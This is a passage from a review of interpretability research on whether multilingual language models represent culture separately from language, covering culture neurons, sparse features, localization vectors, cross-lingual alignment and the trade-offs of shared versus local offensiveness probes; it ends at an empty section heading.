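If a model represented culture separately from language, researchers could remove the language from a politeness direction and examine what was left. They have looked for this separation in single neurons, sparse features, steering vectors and the paths from a question to its answer. Most of their test questions are about facts, such as which sport is popular in a country, because factual answers are easy to score.

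### Culture neurons

A neuron is a small unit within a layer that outputs one number for each token. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, searched four open models for neurons that are active mainly on texts from one culture. They used English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian texts. For each neuron they measured p(k), the share of culture k's tokens on which its output is above zero, and calculated an entropy score H:

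q(k) = p(k) / Σ p(j)

H = −Σ q(k) log q(k)

H is zero if the neuron is active for only one culture, and log 6, or about 1.79, if it is equally active for all six. A neuron that is active on 30% of Persian tokens and 2% of tokens from each of the other five cultures has an H of about 0.96. The 1% of neurons with the lowest H count as culture neurons, or about 4,600 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Namazifard and Galke used the same calculation to find language neurons, with 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. For the culture neurons, they used 10 million tokens per culture from MUREL, which they assembled from 69 datasets of proverbs, poems, survey answers and similar material. They then removed the Persian language neurons from the Persian culture neurons, did the same for the other cultures, and called the rest "pure" culture neurons. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained.

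To test what these neurons do, they set the neurons' outputs to zero and measured perplexity on other texts from MUREL. Perplexity rises when a model gives the actual words a lower probability. Removing one culture's neurons raised perplexity on that culture's texts and had little effect on other cultures' texts, while removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed almost nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing only the pure neurons produced about 76.3% of the increase in perplexity.

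The 1% cutoff alone could create many pure neurons. A neuron that just makes the culture list and just misses the language list counts as pure, even though its two scores are almost equally extreme. Suppose both scores measure a single property with some random error, and are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.84. About 57% of the neurons in the lowest 1% on one score would then fall outside the lowest 1% on the other, which matches the 56.7% that Namazifard and Galke found. Entropy scores are not normally distributed, so this estimate is rough, but their figure is only weak evidence that pure neurons are a separate group.

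A wider definition of language neurons would give a better test. If researchers removed every neuron in the lowest 5% on the language score, only about 16% of the culture neurons would remain in this single-property case. Many more should remain if culture neurons are distinct from language neurons.

The two collections of text differ in more than culture. Wikipedia is formal prose, while MUREL includes poetry, slang and dialect. A neuron that responds to Swiss German spellings would activate often on MUREL and rarely on Wikipedia, so it would count as a pure culture neuron. The perplexity results cannot rule this out, because the test texts came from MUREL too. Each culture also has texts in only one language, so a crossed design, with English texts about Persian customs and Persian texts about English ones, would be more informative.

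The subtraction may also remove some cultural content. Ying and colleagues found that neurons specialized for a language were often more active when a question in that language concerned the matching culture. This occurred mainly when using that language improved the answers. Some language neurons may therefore help the model retrieve local knowledge.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, could not reproduce the result in Gemma-3-12B, which the earlier study also tested. When they removed the neurons chosen by entropy, the model's scores on cultural questions hardly changed. They suspect that these neurons, which lie in the earliest and latest layers, respond to typical strings of tokens. The two studies used different measures, so a neuron could affect perplexity without affecting answers.

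Yamamoto and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the answer instead. They multiplied each neuron's output n by the gradient of the probability P of the correct answer:

score = n × ∂P/∂n

This score approximates how much P would fall if the neuron's output were zero. They discarded neurons that also scored high on a reading exercise in which the answer is simply a country named in the passage. In Gemma-3-12B, the remaining neurons made up less than 1% of the total, but removing them lowered accuracy on everyday cultural knowledge from 64.2% to 37.9%. Guessing would give 25%, and removing random neurons left accuracy at 63.6%. The models could still do the reading exercise almost perfectly, so the neurons do more than detect the name of a country.

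Removing the neurons for Mexico most impaired the model's answers to questions about Mexico, followed by those about Spain. The questions were in English, so the countries' shared use of Spanish cannot have affected the wording, though the model may have learned about both countries from Spanish texts.

### Sparse features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore used a sparse autoencoder, as Kialy and colleagues did for slang. It converts the activations a into a much longer list of features f:

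f = ReLU(Wa + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts W and b so that a second matrix can reconstruct a from the few features above zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

Zou and colleagues collected 1,500 questions for each of 14 cultures, from China and Mexico to Assam and northern Nigeria. They scored each feature by its average activation on questions about one culture minus its average on questions about the others. They also checked that the feature became more active when they added the culture to a question. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, one feature was much more active for China than for any other culture.

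Rewording a question changed the highest-scoring features little, but changing its format had more effect. In the early layers, two questions in the same format shared more top features than a direct question and a fill-in-the-blank question about the same culture. This reversed from about layer 19. In the last layers, the overlap between the two formats was about 0.25 for the same culture and less than 0.10 for different cultures. An overlap of 0.25 means that two lists of five features have two in common.

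Removing the top-ranked features had a large effect at some layers. At layer 23 of Gemma-2-9B, removing the top ten lowered multiple-choice accuracy from about 0.57 to 0.31, while removing ten random features made little difference.

However, all of these questions name the culture. A feature that represented only which country a question is about would be stable under rewording. Removing it would leave the model with a question such as "What is the most famous traditional sport?", which has no single right answer. The drop to 0.31, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, could therefore come from removing the identity of the country rather than knowledge about it. The reading exercise that Yamamoto and colleagues used would help distinguish these explanations.

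Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, removed the country names from statements about 22 countries and regions, then trained a linear probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations for those statements. The probe identified the right country or region with an F1 score of 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing, so the activations carry cultural information even without the name. That information may consist largely of typical foods and places, because some of the features they found respond to specific items, such as olive oil for Mediterranean countries.

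Both studies relied mainly on English text. This rules out language as the reason features for China and Mexico differ, but it leaves open whether the same features become active when someone asks about China in Chinese.

Zou and colleagues also steered the models with their features, which clearly influenced the answers. Averaged over the eight cultures with separate results, steering raised accuracy from 0.53 to 0.62 in Gemma-2-9B, while a prompt that stressed the culture raised it to 0.59. In Llama-3.1-8B, both methods raised it from 0.60 to 0.65.

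### Naming the country and using its language

People seldom mention their country when they ask a chatbot something, and a model may not infer it from the language they write in. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual color there.

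They measured this difference with questions that offer a local answer and an American one, for example whether the user's name is more likely to be Sergey or Bill. In the explicit version, the question is in English and follows a sentence such as "I live in Russia". In the implicit version, the question is in Russian and mentions no country. The gap is accuracy on the explicit version minus accuracy on the implicit one.

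Across seven models from 2024, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points for Bangladesh in Aya-8B, a model designed for multilingual use. Aya's accuracy in Bengali was therefore at most 32%, worse than guessing between two answers. It must often have given the American answer or no valid answer. GPT-4o had gaps of 7 to 15 points for the four countries where English is not the main language.

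Some of the gap may come from weaker language skills, because the two versions differ in language as well as in whether they name the country. GPT-4o also declined to answer many questions about names and cities when they didn't name a country, which is reasonable because a person writing in French may live in Dakar or Montreal.

Models choose the local answer more often when the prompt hints at the user's culture, so lack of knowledge is not the main cause of the gap between prompts that name the country and prompts that don't. Gemma-2-27B chose the local answer 73% of the time when the prompt stated neither the user's language nor country, and 88% when it stated only the language, about the same as when it named the country. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, stating the language raised the figure only from 56% to 65%, while naming the country raised it to 90%. Adding one local word, such as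 "baklava" or "lira", cut the Turkish gap in Gemma-2-9B from 38 points to 21.

### Localization vectors

Veselovsky and colleagues then tried to get the local answer without naming the country. They selected questions to which Gemma-2-9B gave the Turkish answer when the prompt included "I live in Turkey" and the American answer when it didn't. The localization vector is the difference between the model's mean activations at the last token for the prompts with and without that sentence. Both sets of prompts are in the same language, so the effect of language largely cancels out. The researchers added the vector at one layer while the model generated its answer.

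Adding vectors from English prompts also made local answers more common for questions in other languages, and subtracting them made American answers more common. The table gives the share of Turkish answers to questions in Turkish. In the version with five answers, each answer comes from a different culture. Veselovsky and colleagues did not report a result for the vector from English prompts for this version.

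| Condition | Two possible answers | Five possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.559 | 0.285 |
| Vector averaged over the other cultures | 0.680 | 0.441 |
| Turkish vector from Turkish prompts | 0.704 | 0.526 |
| Turkish vector from English prompts | 0.763 | – |
| Country named in the prompt | 0.919 | 0.841 |

With two answers, the averaged vector closed about a third of the gap between no steering and naming the country, although it contained nothing from the Turkish prompts, while Turkey's own vector closed 40%. A vector built only from questions about names reached 0.783 across all question types combined, so the effect isn't tied to one topic. These figures are somewhat favorable because the researchers chose the best layer and strength for each vector.

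An averaged vector might only steer the model away from American answers, since one of the two answers was always American. Consistent with this, the researchers had to subtract the vector to get more American answers to English questions. The results with five answers are harder to explain this way. Choosing at random among the four other cultures would give the Turkish answer a quarter of the time, well below the observed 0.441. Adding the averaged vector also raised the share of American answers to English questions from 0.219 to 0.371. The vector therefore seems, at least partly, to favor answers that fit the language of the question. The effect was small in French, where the share of local answers rose only from 0.233 to 0.292.

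Steering with country vectors also lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points from 68.8% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and by 8 to 11 points from 65.1% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA losses were largest for topics such as superstition and religion and small for health and economics, so some of them may result from a change in cultural setting. But the American vector also lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by almost 8 points, which suggests that steering did more general damage too.

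The vectors are also imprecise, and each evidently points toward a region as much as a country. When the researchers asked in English for a local dish with the Turkish vector applied, the model generated a recipe for muhammara and labeled it Syrian. When they asked for a traditional dance with the Bangladeshi vector applied, it generated a description of the Indian dance Bharatanatyam.

### Steering with language instead

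Contrasting two languages gives a weaker vector than contrasting prompts that do and don't name a country. When Veselovsky and colleagues subtracted the activations for English questions from those for their Turkish translations, the resulting vector raised the share of Turkish answers from 0.559 to only 0.654.

In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested language vectors on a wider set of countries. They made each vector by averaging the activations on 1,000 ordinary sentences in one language and subtracting the average for translations into the other languages. Adding these vectors to Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, improved accuracy on cultural questions by at most 1.5 points for any one region and lowered it for some. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect, so the language vectors did influence accuracy, but often didn't improve it.

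The gains may be small partly because the questions already name the country, so a language vector has little to add. The method also gives every Spanish-speaking country the same vector, because the sentences come from one general version of Spanish. Al Ghussin and colleagues acknowledge that this treats language and culture as the same thing. Even so, the two studies together suggest that the direction that makes an answer local differs from the direction that represents the language.

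### Tracing the path to an answer

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Language over Content*. They traced how Gemma-2-2B completes statements such as "The most famous football player in the UK is". They used transcoders, which break a layer's computation into features much as a sparse autoencoder breaks down activations, and measured how much each feature contributes to later ones. This produced a network of weighted connections from the prompt to the answer.

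They chose 50 questions and asked them about seven countries: South Korea, North Korea, the United States, Britain, Spain, Mexico and China. They translated every set into all seven countries' language varieties and measured the overlap between two networks as

overlap = Σ min(w₁, w₂) / Σ max(w₁, w₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the same connection in the two networks. The overlap is 1 if the networks are identical and 0 if they have no connection in common.

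The overlap was between 0.15 and 0.56 when the question stayed in English and the country changed, but never above 0.03 when the country stayed the same and the language changed, for example from English to Spanish. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model's cultural knowledge lies mainly in paths that depend on language.

The figures for English suggest that something simpler than culture or language accounts for much of the variation.

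| Countries compared, with questions in English | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two of South Korea, North Korea, the US and the UK | 0.30–0.56 |
| Two of Spain, Mexico and China | 0.43–0.54 |
| One country from each group | 0.15–0.19 |

Spain overlaps far more with China than with the UK, which is hard to explain by culture. But "Spain", "Mexico" and "China" are single words, while "South Korea" and "the UK" are two. If the networks record where in the sentence each feature is active, an extra word in the name shifts everything after it and lowers the overlap.

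The questions in Korean show a similar pattern. The usual Korean names for North Korea, the United States, Britain and China have two syllables each, and these four countries overlap with one another by 0.35 to 0.59. Their overlap with Spain and Mexico, whose names are longer, is at most 0.05. South Korea is grouped with Spain and Mexico, as it would be if the questions used its long formal name, *Daehan Minguk*. Name length may therefore explain why the two Koreas overlap unusually little in Korean, which Cho and colleagues leave as an open question.

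If one extra word can lower the overlap this much, a translation with a different length and word order would have a very low overlap even if the model treated the culture the same way. Researchers could check this by comparing English questions with longer English paraphrases. An overlap near 0.03 would mean the method mostly detects changes in wording.

### Different paths with a common stage

Localization vectors can transfer between languages even if the paths are as different as Cho and colleagues report. They scaled the weights in each network to add up to 1, so if two networks share a fraction s of their weight, the overlap is s/(2 − s). An overlap of 0.02 means the networks share about 4% of their weight. A model could use different features for Turkish and English when reading a question and writing the answer, but go through the same small stage in between. A vector added at that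 stage would work in both languages.

Such a stage would fit the usual account of the middle layers, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reviews further evidence for that account. It also cites a finding that writing a language in the Latin alphabet instead of its own script activates a largely different set of features. Feature overlap can therefore be low even when the language and meaning stay the same.

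In two experiments on Gemma-2-9B, interventions had their strongest effects in similar layers. Veselovsky and colleagues copied the last token's activations from a prompt that named the country into one that did not. The local answer became most likely when they did this between about layers 23 and 30 of the model's 42. Copying from a translated question into an English one had a weaker effect in the same layers. The features that Zou and colleagues removed mattered most between layers 22 and 26. But most of the culture neurons that Namazifard and Galke found are in the upper layers, where a model chooses words in the right language. This is another reason to suspect that some of those neurons represent language.

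A common stage might not contain the cultural knowledge itself. The localization vector might only set the model to answer for the local setting, and later layers might then retrieve the answer through language-specific features. Researchers could test this by copying middle-layer activations from an English question about Turkish food into a Korean sentence that names no country. If the model completed the Korean sentence with the Turkish dish, the knowledge would already be present in a form that both languages can use.

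### From facts to evaluative concepts

Yamamoto and colleagues tested the same neurons on etiquette and on predicting answers to the World Values Survey. Their results give some idea of how far the findings about facts, such as the color of pumpkins in Japan, extend to norms and values, such as how polite a request is. The table shows Gemma-3-12B's scores.

| Test | Guessing | Intact model | Culture neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
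|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 25.0 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
| Etiquette | 33.3 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| Survey values | 49.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 |

Disabling the neurons removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing on everyday knowledge, but only a quarter on etiquette and two fifths on values. In two of the six models, Phi-4 and Falcon3, the score on values rose slightly. When the researchers disabled the neurons for a single country, the effect was also less clearly specific to that country on etiquette than on knowledge. They had selected the neurons using questions about food, work and sport, so a smaller effect on other topics is expected. In most of the models, the neurons for everyday knowledge partly overlap with those for norms and values.

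Arif and colleagues studied social norms using 9,261 scenarios, such as one about whether a host in Indonesia should open a present straight away. Without the country's name, 40% to 52% of the advice from their three models fitted the local norm. Naming the country raised this to between 58% and 75%, so the gap exists for norms as well as facts. The further the country's name moved the activations, the more the advice improved.

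When a prompt named the country but misstated one of its norms, for example by saying that Indonesians open presents immediately, only 16% to 43% of the models' advice matched the real norm. In Llama-3.1-8B, preventing the model from using the false statement in layers 12 to 15 reversed most of the effect, so the model still had the correct norm. True statements took effect in the same layers. Steering a model toward a country may therefore fail to make it follow that country's norms if the prompt contradicts them.

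Arif and colleagues did not vary the language, so none of this separates the norm from the language. Applying localization vectors to concept directions also faces a more basic obstacle. If the polite and rude texts used to compute a politeness direction are all set in Japan, whatever represents the Japanese setting cancels out. The difference between the Japanese and English politeness directions could then contain almost nothing of Japan's localization vector, even if Japanese speakers have a different concept of politeness.

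A cultural difference in the concept would instead be an interaction, in which the setting changes how much a breach of rank matters. Researchers could test for this without changing the language by using the English posts that people in Singapore and the United States judged differently. They could build a Singaporean localization vector from questions about names and food, add it while a model rates how offensive the posts are, and compare the ratings with both countries' labels. If the ratings moved toward the Singaporean labels, and vectors for other countries did not have the same effect, the representation that localizes facts would also affect evaluative judgments. If the model gave more Singaporean answers about food but rated the posts as before, localization vectors would be of little use for finding culture in an offensiveness direction.

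## The cost of one shared representation

Suppose a developer wants a single offensiveness probe for languages A and B from the two-axis example, where axis 1 was the strength of an insulting word and axis 2 was a breach of rank. A's direction was (1, 0) and B's was (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.9, 0.3), or about (0.95, 0.32) when rescaled to length 1. An act that only breaches rank, at (0, 1), scores 0.6 on B's direction but 0.32 on the shared one. With a threshold of 0.5, the shared probe misses this act, which B's speakers find offensive.

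Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would flag the breach in B, but also in A, where speakers don't mind it. If the developer lowered it for B alone, the probe would also flag a mild insult at (0.35, 0), which scores 0.33 on the shared direction but only 0.28 on B's own. The insult scores higher than the breach on the shared direction, so no threshold on that direction can flag the breach without also flagging the insult.

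The error grows as B's share of the average shrinks. With nine languages like A and one like B, the average is (0.98, 0.06), and the breach scores only about 0.06.

All this assumes that A and B differ in content. If they differ only in encoding, the developer can rotate B's activations back before averaging, and the average loses nothing.

Averaging also leaves the model unchanged, so the developer can go back to B's own direction. Training a model to represent its languages more similarly changes its activations, which may be harder to undo.

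### Four ways of aligning languages

Cross-lingual alignment is training or intervention that makes a model's representations of different languages more alike. Developers use it so that a model can apply in Korean what it learned in English. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) asked whether alignment also causes cultural erasure, in which a model loses the ability to give answers that should differ between cultures. They tried four methods on Gemma 3 12B, a 48-layer model from 2025, in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

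The simplest method, multilingual instruction tuning, trains the model on 6,000 English instructions and replies together with their machine translations. Parallel texts tend to bring activations closer together, even though nothing in this training compares activations.

Middle-layer alignment alternates that training with a second objective. For each sentence, it averages the activations at layer 24 over all the tokens, then minimizes

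L = −log [exp(cos(h, h′)) / Σ exp(cos(h, h_b))]

Here h and h′ are the averages for a sentence and its translation, and the sum runs over the sentences h_b in the same training batch. The loss falls as the averages for translations point in more similar directions and those for unrelated sentences point in more different ones.

Cross-lingual optimization gives the model a question and two versions of the same reply, one in English and one in another language, and trains it to prefer the version in the language of the question. This is meant to let the model express in the other language what it knows from English.

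English steering needs no training. It subtracts the mean activation on translated questions from the mean on the English versions, then adds twice this difference at layer 20 while the model answers.

Han and colleagues measured the effects with two multiple-choice tests. Global MMLU consists of exam questions whose answers should be the same in every language. BLEnD contains questions about everyday life in particular places, such as which sports people there like to watch. The researchers removed the place name from each BLEnD question, so the model had to infer the country from the language. The table gives the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points.

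| Method | Exam questions, average | Local questions, average | Largest local loss in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual instruction tuning | +0.9 | −0.7 | −1.5 (Korean) |
| Middle-layer alignment | +2.3 | −2.7 | −6.1 (Greek) |
| Cross-lingual optimization | +1.9 | −3.4 | −7.2 (Arabic) |
| English steering | +0.3 | −0.6 | −2.0 (Chinese) |

Accuracy on local questions fell in 23 of the 24 combinations of method and language and did not change in the other. About 40% of the BLEnD questions had an American or British answer among the options. Models chose that answer more often as training went on, so American or British answers replaced at least some of the local ones.

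Han and colleagues describe a trade-off in which methods that transfer more knowledge also lose more local answers. The averages only partly fit this, since middle-layer alignment transferred more knowledge than cross-lingual optimization but lost fewer local answers.

It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from making representations alike. All three training methods used replies translated from English, which could teach a model to give English speakers' answers in Korean regardless of how its activations changed. The two methods with the largest losses also used a learning rate ten times that of plain instruction tuning, so they may have overwritten more of the model's earlier knowledge. A control with the same learning rate and replies written by native speakers would help separate these causes. English steering avoids both problems, but its effects were small.

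BLEnD's scoring adds to the uncertainty by equating each language with one country. It uses Spain for Spanish and Algeria for Arabic, so it marks a Mexican answer to a Spanish question wrong. A question in Arabic also does little to indicate that the expected answer is Algerian.

### Steering at two layers

Han and colleagues then tried to restore the local answers by steering. They built a localization vector from BLEnD questions with and without the place name, much as Veselovsky and colleagues did with sentences such as "I live in Turkey". They tested this vector and the English one at each layer of the instruction-tuned model. The English vector worked best at layer 20 and the localization vector at layer 28.

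In the original model, the localization vector raised accuracy on local questions from 47.6% to only 48.7% at layer 20 but to 55.3% at layer 28, with no loss on the exam questions. Han and colleagues also point out that the English and localization vectors are nearly parallel or opposite in the early layers but nearly perpendicular at layer 28, which should let them work independently. The angle is weak evidence for this, because unrelated vectors would also be nearly perpendicular.

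Adding the English vector at layer 20 and the localization vector at layer 28 gave the original model 55.4% on local questions and 59.4% on exam questions. The English vector added only about 0.2 points to each score, so almost all of the local improvement came from the localization vector.

The same combination raised the model trained with cross-lingual optimization from 44.3% to 50.9% on local questions. This is more than the original model scored without steering, so the training had left much of the local knowledge intact. But steering both models widened the gap between them from 3.4 points to 4.5. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment permanently destroys some cultural knowledge.

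That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The researchers chose the layers using a different model, and a model with more training may respond best to another layer or strength. They could test for lost knowledge more directly by putting the place names back. If the trained model then answered as well as the original, it would still have the knowledge and only have stopped using the language as a clue to the country.

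The results apply to concept directions only by analogy. Choosing the right sport for Greece requires a fact and a guess about the user's country, while judging an email to a professor requires weighing rank against other considerations. Alignment could leave that weighing unchanged, or it could reduce cultural differences in it without changing any answers about food. To find out, researchers could build offensiveness directions from local labels before and after alignment and check which set better predicts the judgments of new local raters.

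### Later tests

Studies from 2026 used other methods and found smaller or less regular losses. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, trained three models to rank possible answers in the same order in every language. They trained only on questions with universal answers, then tested the models on GeoMLAMA, a set of questions about geography and customs. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the GeoMLAMA questions whose answers differ between languages fell by at most 1.5 points in Chinese and rose in Persian.

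There were only 100 such questions for Chinese and 60 for Persian, so the test could easily miss a loss of three points. On BLEnD, where the models wrote their own answers, the largest loss outside English was 4.3 points, in Gemma 3 4B. Losses in Qwen2.5 and Aya were about half a point at most.

Qi and colleagues conclude that a trade-off is not inevitable. Their training may have preserved local answers because it had little effect on other kinds of questions. After training on factual statements, for example, the models were hardly more consistent on exam questions. The methods that Han and colleagues tested improved scores on exams not used in training, and this broader effect may be why they disrupted more local answers.

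One result in the newer study looks more like erasure than the study acknowledges. The study also tested INCLINE, a method that maps activations toward English while the model runs. When fitted on factual statements, INCLINE lowered GeoMLAMA accuracy by 11 to 15 points, which the study attributes to general damage. This explanation fits Aya, which also lost 16 points on the factual statements. But Gemma 3 lost only 0.4 points on those statements and 11.2 on GeoMLAMA, which is consistent with the mapping mainly harming local answers.

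In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) asked models cultural questions in eight languages, took the most common answer to each question, and trained the model to prefer that answer in all eight. They then tested the models on the original BLEnD questions. For countries included in the training, accuracy fell by 0.3 points in Qwen2.5-3B, 1.6 in Gemma-2-27B and 7.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's loss cannot come only from a change in which country it assumes, because the BLEnD questions name the country. A variant that treated the majority answer less strictly recovered most of Llama's lost accuracy.

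Alignment can also carry local knowledge from one language to another. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) reports that training a model on the answers it gives consistently across languages improved its BLEnD scores in English but sometimes lowered them in languages with little training data.

Another approach is to align only part of the representation. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) uses LEACE to separate out whatever a linear classifier could use to identify the language, then aligns the rest. This protects a local norm only if the norm helps identify the language. A view about rank that Korean and Japanese texts share, but English ones don't, might fall partly in the aligned part.

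### The case for one standard

A threat does the same harm in Swahili as in English, and people who receive one should have the same protection in both. Separate probes for each language could make that protection unequal, because speakers of languages with few labeled texts would get the least reliable probes. A common standard also makes moderation predictable. If a platform removes a post in English but leaves its translation up, users can evade the rule by switching languages.

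Pooling also reduces sampling noise. In the model-written stories discussed earlier, a vector built from n pairs had an average squared error of about 2.75/n. Averaging A's and B's vectors halves this error but adds 0.1, the squared distance between B's true direction and the average. The two errors are equal when

2.75/n = 2.75/(2n) + 0.1

which gives n ≈ 14. With fewer than 14 pairs per language, the shared direction would on average be closer to B's true direction than one built from B's own texts. Real posts with a few ratings each are much noisier than clear-cut stories, so the break-even point could be in the hundreds.

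In two studies with real data, combining data from several languages or countries worked better than using data from one. In Gemma-3, Laurent and colleagues steered lower-resource languages such as Icelandic more successfully with multilingual word lists than with English ones alone. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict value judgments from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. They had only 203 training questions in Sinhala, and training on all three countries raised accuracy on the Sri Lankan questions to 0.873, from 0.834 with Sinhala alone.

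A model can also adapt too readily, since inferring a person's culture from their language will often give the wrong result. In one example from Resck and colleagues, a model has information that the user is British but names Cervantes instead of Shakespeare when the conversation is in Spanish. They measured how well answers agreed across languages on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Without a stated nationality, the three models scored 0.31, 0.41 and 0.58. Stating one raised the averages only to 0.32, 0.42 and 0.62, so the language still influenced the answers even when the models had better information.

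### The case for local variation

The right answer to some questions depends on the culture. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to tip in a restaurant. The usual answer is yes in English and no in Japanese, so a model that gives everyone the English answer is wrong about Japan.

Local variation matters even in medicine. Bui and colleagues compare osteoporosis guidelines. American doctors assess fracture risk with bone density and a tool that uses about ten variables, while the guidelines in German-speaking countries use about 50 more. Bui and colleagues also describe research on a health chatbot for women in India, whose dietary advice lost points on a standard benchmark because the fish it recommended were not on a list for the American market.

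Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language. About 61% of language-technology researchers and 54% of medical professionals wanted the same answer, compared with 19% of anthropologists. The question offered only two positions, and many respondents might have preferred to keep the explanation of how a drug works the same and let screening advice vary. Bui and colleagues found no research on which policy helps patients make better decisions.

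A shared direction may also be mostly English, even if averaging gives each language equal weight. If the labels were translated from English, every language's direction already reflects English speakers' judgments. The model itself may also favor English, since Schut and colleagues found that English vectors often steered other languages best. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that steering a model's output toward English was easier than steering it away in all eight settings that involved English. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently easier.

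The bias also appears in answers from larger models. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, 44 questions such as what the emergency number is. The questions were in 12 languages and named no country. In languages other than English, 50% of responses gave the American answer. The expected share was 26%, because the local answer is sometimes the same as the American one.

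The model more often added the American answer to a correct local one (17.5% of responses) than gave the American answer instead (6.5%). Instruction-tuned models mentioned American answers more than their base models did, largely because they listed more answers in general. The questions were factual, so a similar bias in moral judgments would need a separate test.

Sharing one representation can do the most harm in languages that are unlike the others. In experiments on figurative language by Liu and colleagues, vectors from other languages worked less well in Bengali than Bengali's own vectors did, in all four models. In Qwen3-32B, Bengali's own vectors raised the rate of figurative language from 0.9% to 9.0%, while vectors from other languages raised it to only 2.6%. Differences in script and grammar could explain this gap as well as differences in culture could.

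Giving each language its own direction would not remove the problem, though, because a language's direction is an average over countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that answers to Spanish questions favored Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia and El Salvador. Answers from countries with more speakers generally appeared more often. A "Spanish" politeness direction could override Honduran norms just as an English one could override Spanish ones.

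### Etiquette, harm and the use of a direction

Whether to open a present in front of the giver is a matter of etiquette. No one suffers if the custom differs between countries, and local people know best what will seem rude, so a shared direction has little benefit here beyond lower noise.

Local agreement should count for less when a practice harms people. If most raters in a country see nothing wrong with a slur against a minority, their labels accurately reflect majority opinion, but that is a poor reason to leave the slur online. The people it hurts may be missing from the sample, as Malays largely were from the Singaporean one. A shared standard can protect them, as well as members of a community who disagree with its customs.

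The line between harm and etiquette is itself partly cultural. Raters who object to mockery of the Catholic Church may regard it as a harm to believers, while others see ordinary criticism of an institution. A developer who treats every such case as harm will apply one culture's standard to everyone, but treating them all as etiquette will leave some people unprotected. Developers cannot settle these cases by examining the model's activations.

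Describing a judgment is different from acting on it. A translator who wants to know whether a Korean client will find an email rude needs a description, so the direction should follow Korean labels as closely as possible. A shared direction would give the translator wrong answers. It would also give wrong answers to a sociologist studying attitudes toward domestic violence, who needs an accurate description of those attitudes, however repugnant some may be.

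Using a direction to decide whether to delete a post or refuse a request is normative. The developer has to choose whose standard applies and defend that choice, and local labels are only one consideration. A single system can report that many people in a country accept a practice and still decline to help with it. But a developer who unknowingly uses the same direction for reporting and deciding will either enforce the majority's prejudices as policy, if the direction is local, or present their own policy as local opinion, if it is shared.

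### Correcting the shared direction

One remedy is to keep the shared direction and add back part of the local difference:

v = s + λr

Here s is the average of A's and B's directions, r is what remains of B's direction after subtracting s, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If the true r has a squared length of 0.1, as in the two-axis example, the value of λ with the smallest expected error is

λ = 0.1 / (0.1 + 2.75/(2n))

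With ten pairs per language, λ is about 0.42, and after rescaling to length 1 the breach of rank scores 0.45, still below the 0.5 threshold. With 200 pairs, λ is about 0.94 and the breach scores 0.58. The correction stays small until there is enough local data to trust it. In practice the developer would also have to estimate the 0.1, perhaps from how far other concepts' directions diverge.

To keep wording and topic out of r, the developer should build both directions from the same B-language texts, using local labels for one and labels carried over from A for the other.

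### Using what the user says

A model can also adapt to the country or community that a user names, instead of inferring one from the language. Inferring it could mistake a Turkish speaker who has lived in Berlin for 30 years for a resident of Turkey, or a Honduran for a Spaniard. Resck and colleagues recommend training for consistency only when the user's identity is explicit, because such training could otherwise suppress legitimate differences.

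Current models follow such information imperfectly. When Resck and colleagues gave their three models a nationality, the answers matched it only 42% to 58% of the time. Their consistency training lowered Llama's match rate from 49.9% to 43.1%, so a model can become more consistent by relying less on information about the user.

Stated context may be harder for models to follow on questions of value than on questions of fact. Bui and colleagues gave 11 open models the profession and country of their survey respondents and asked the models the question the respondents had answered. The American doctors had been the least in favor of identical answers, but the models showed no comparable difference between countries. When given the profession of doctor, the models chose identical answers 84% of the time.

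The wording of the prompt also matters. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that naming the region and language in the instructions tended to help with multiple-choice questions. For short-answer questions, a plain instruction often scored better, partly because the more specific one led to long replies that the scoring failed to match.

### Setting several thresholds

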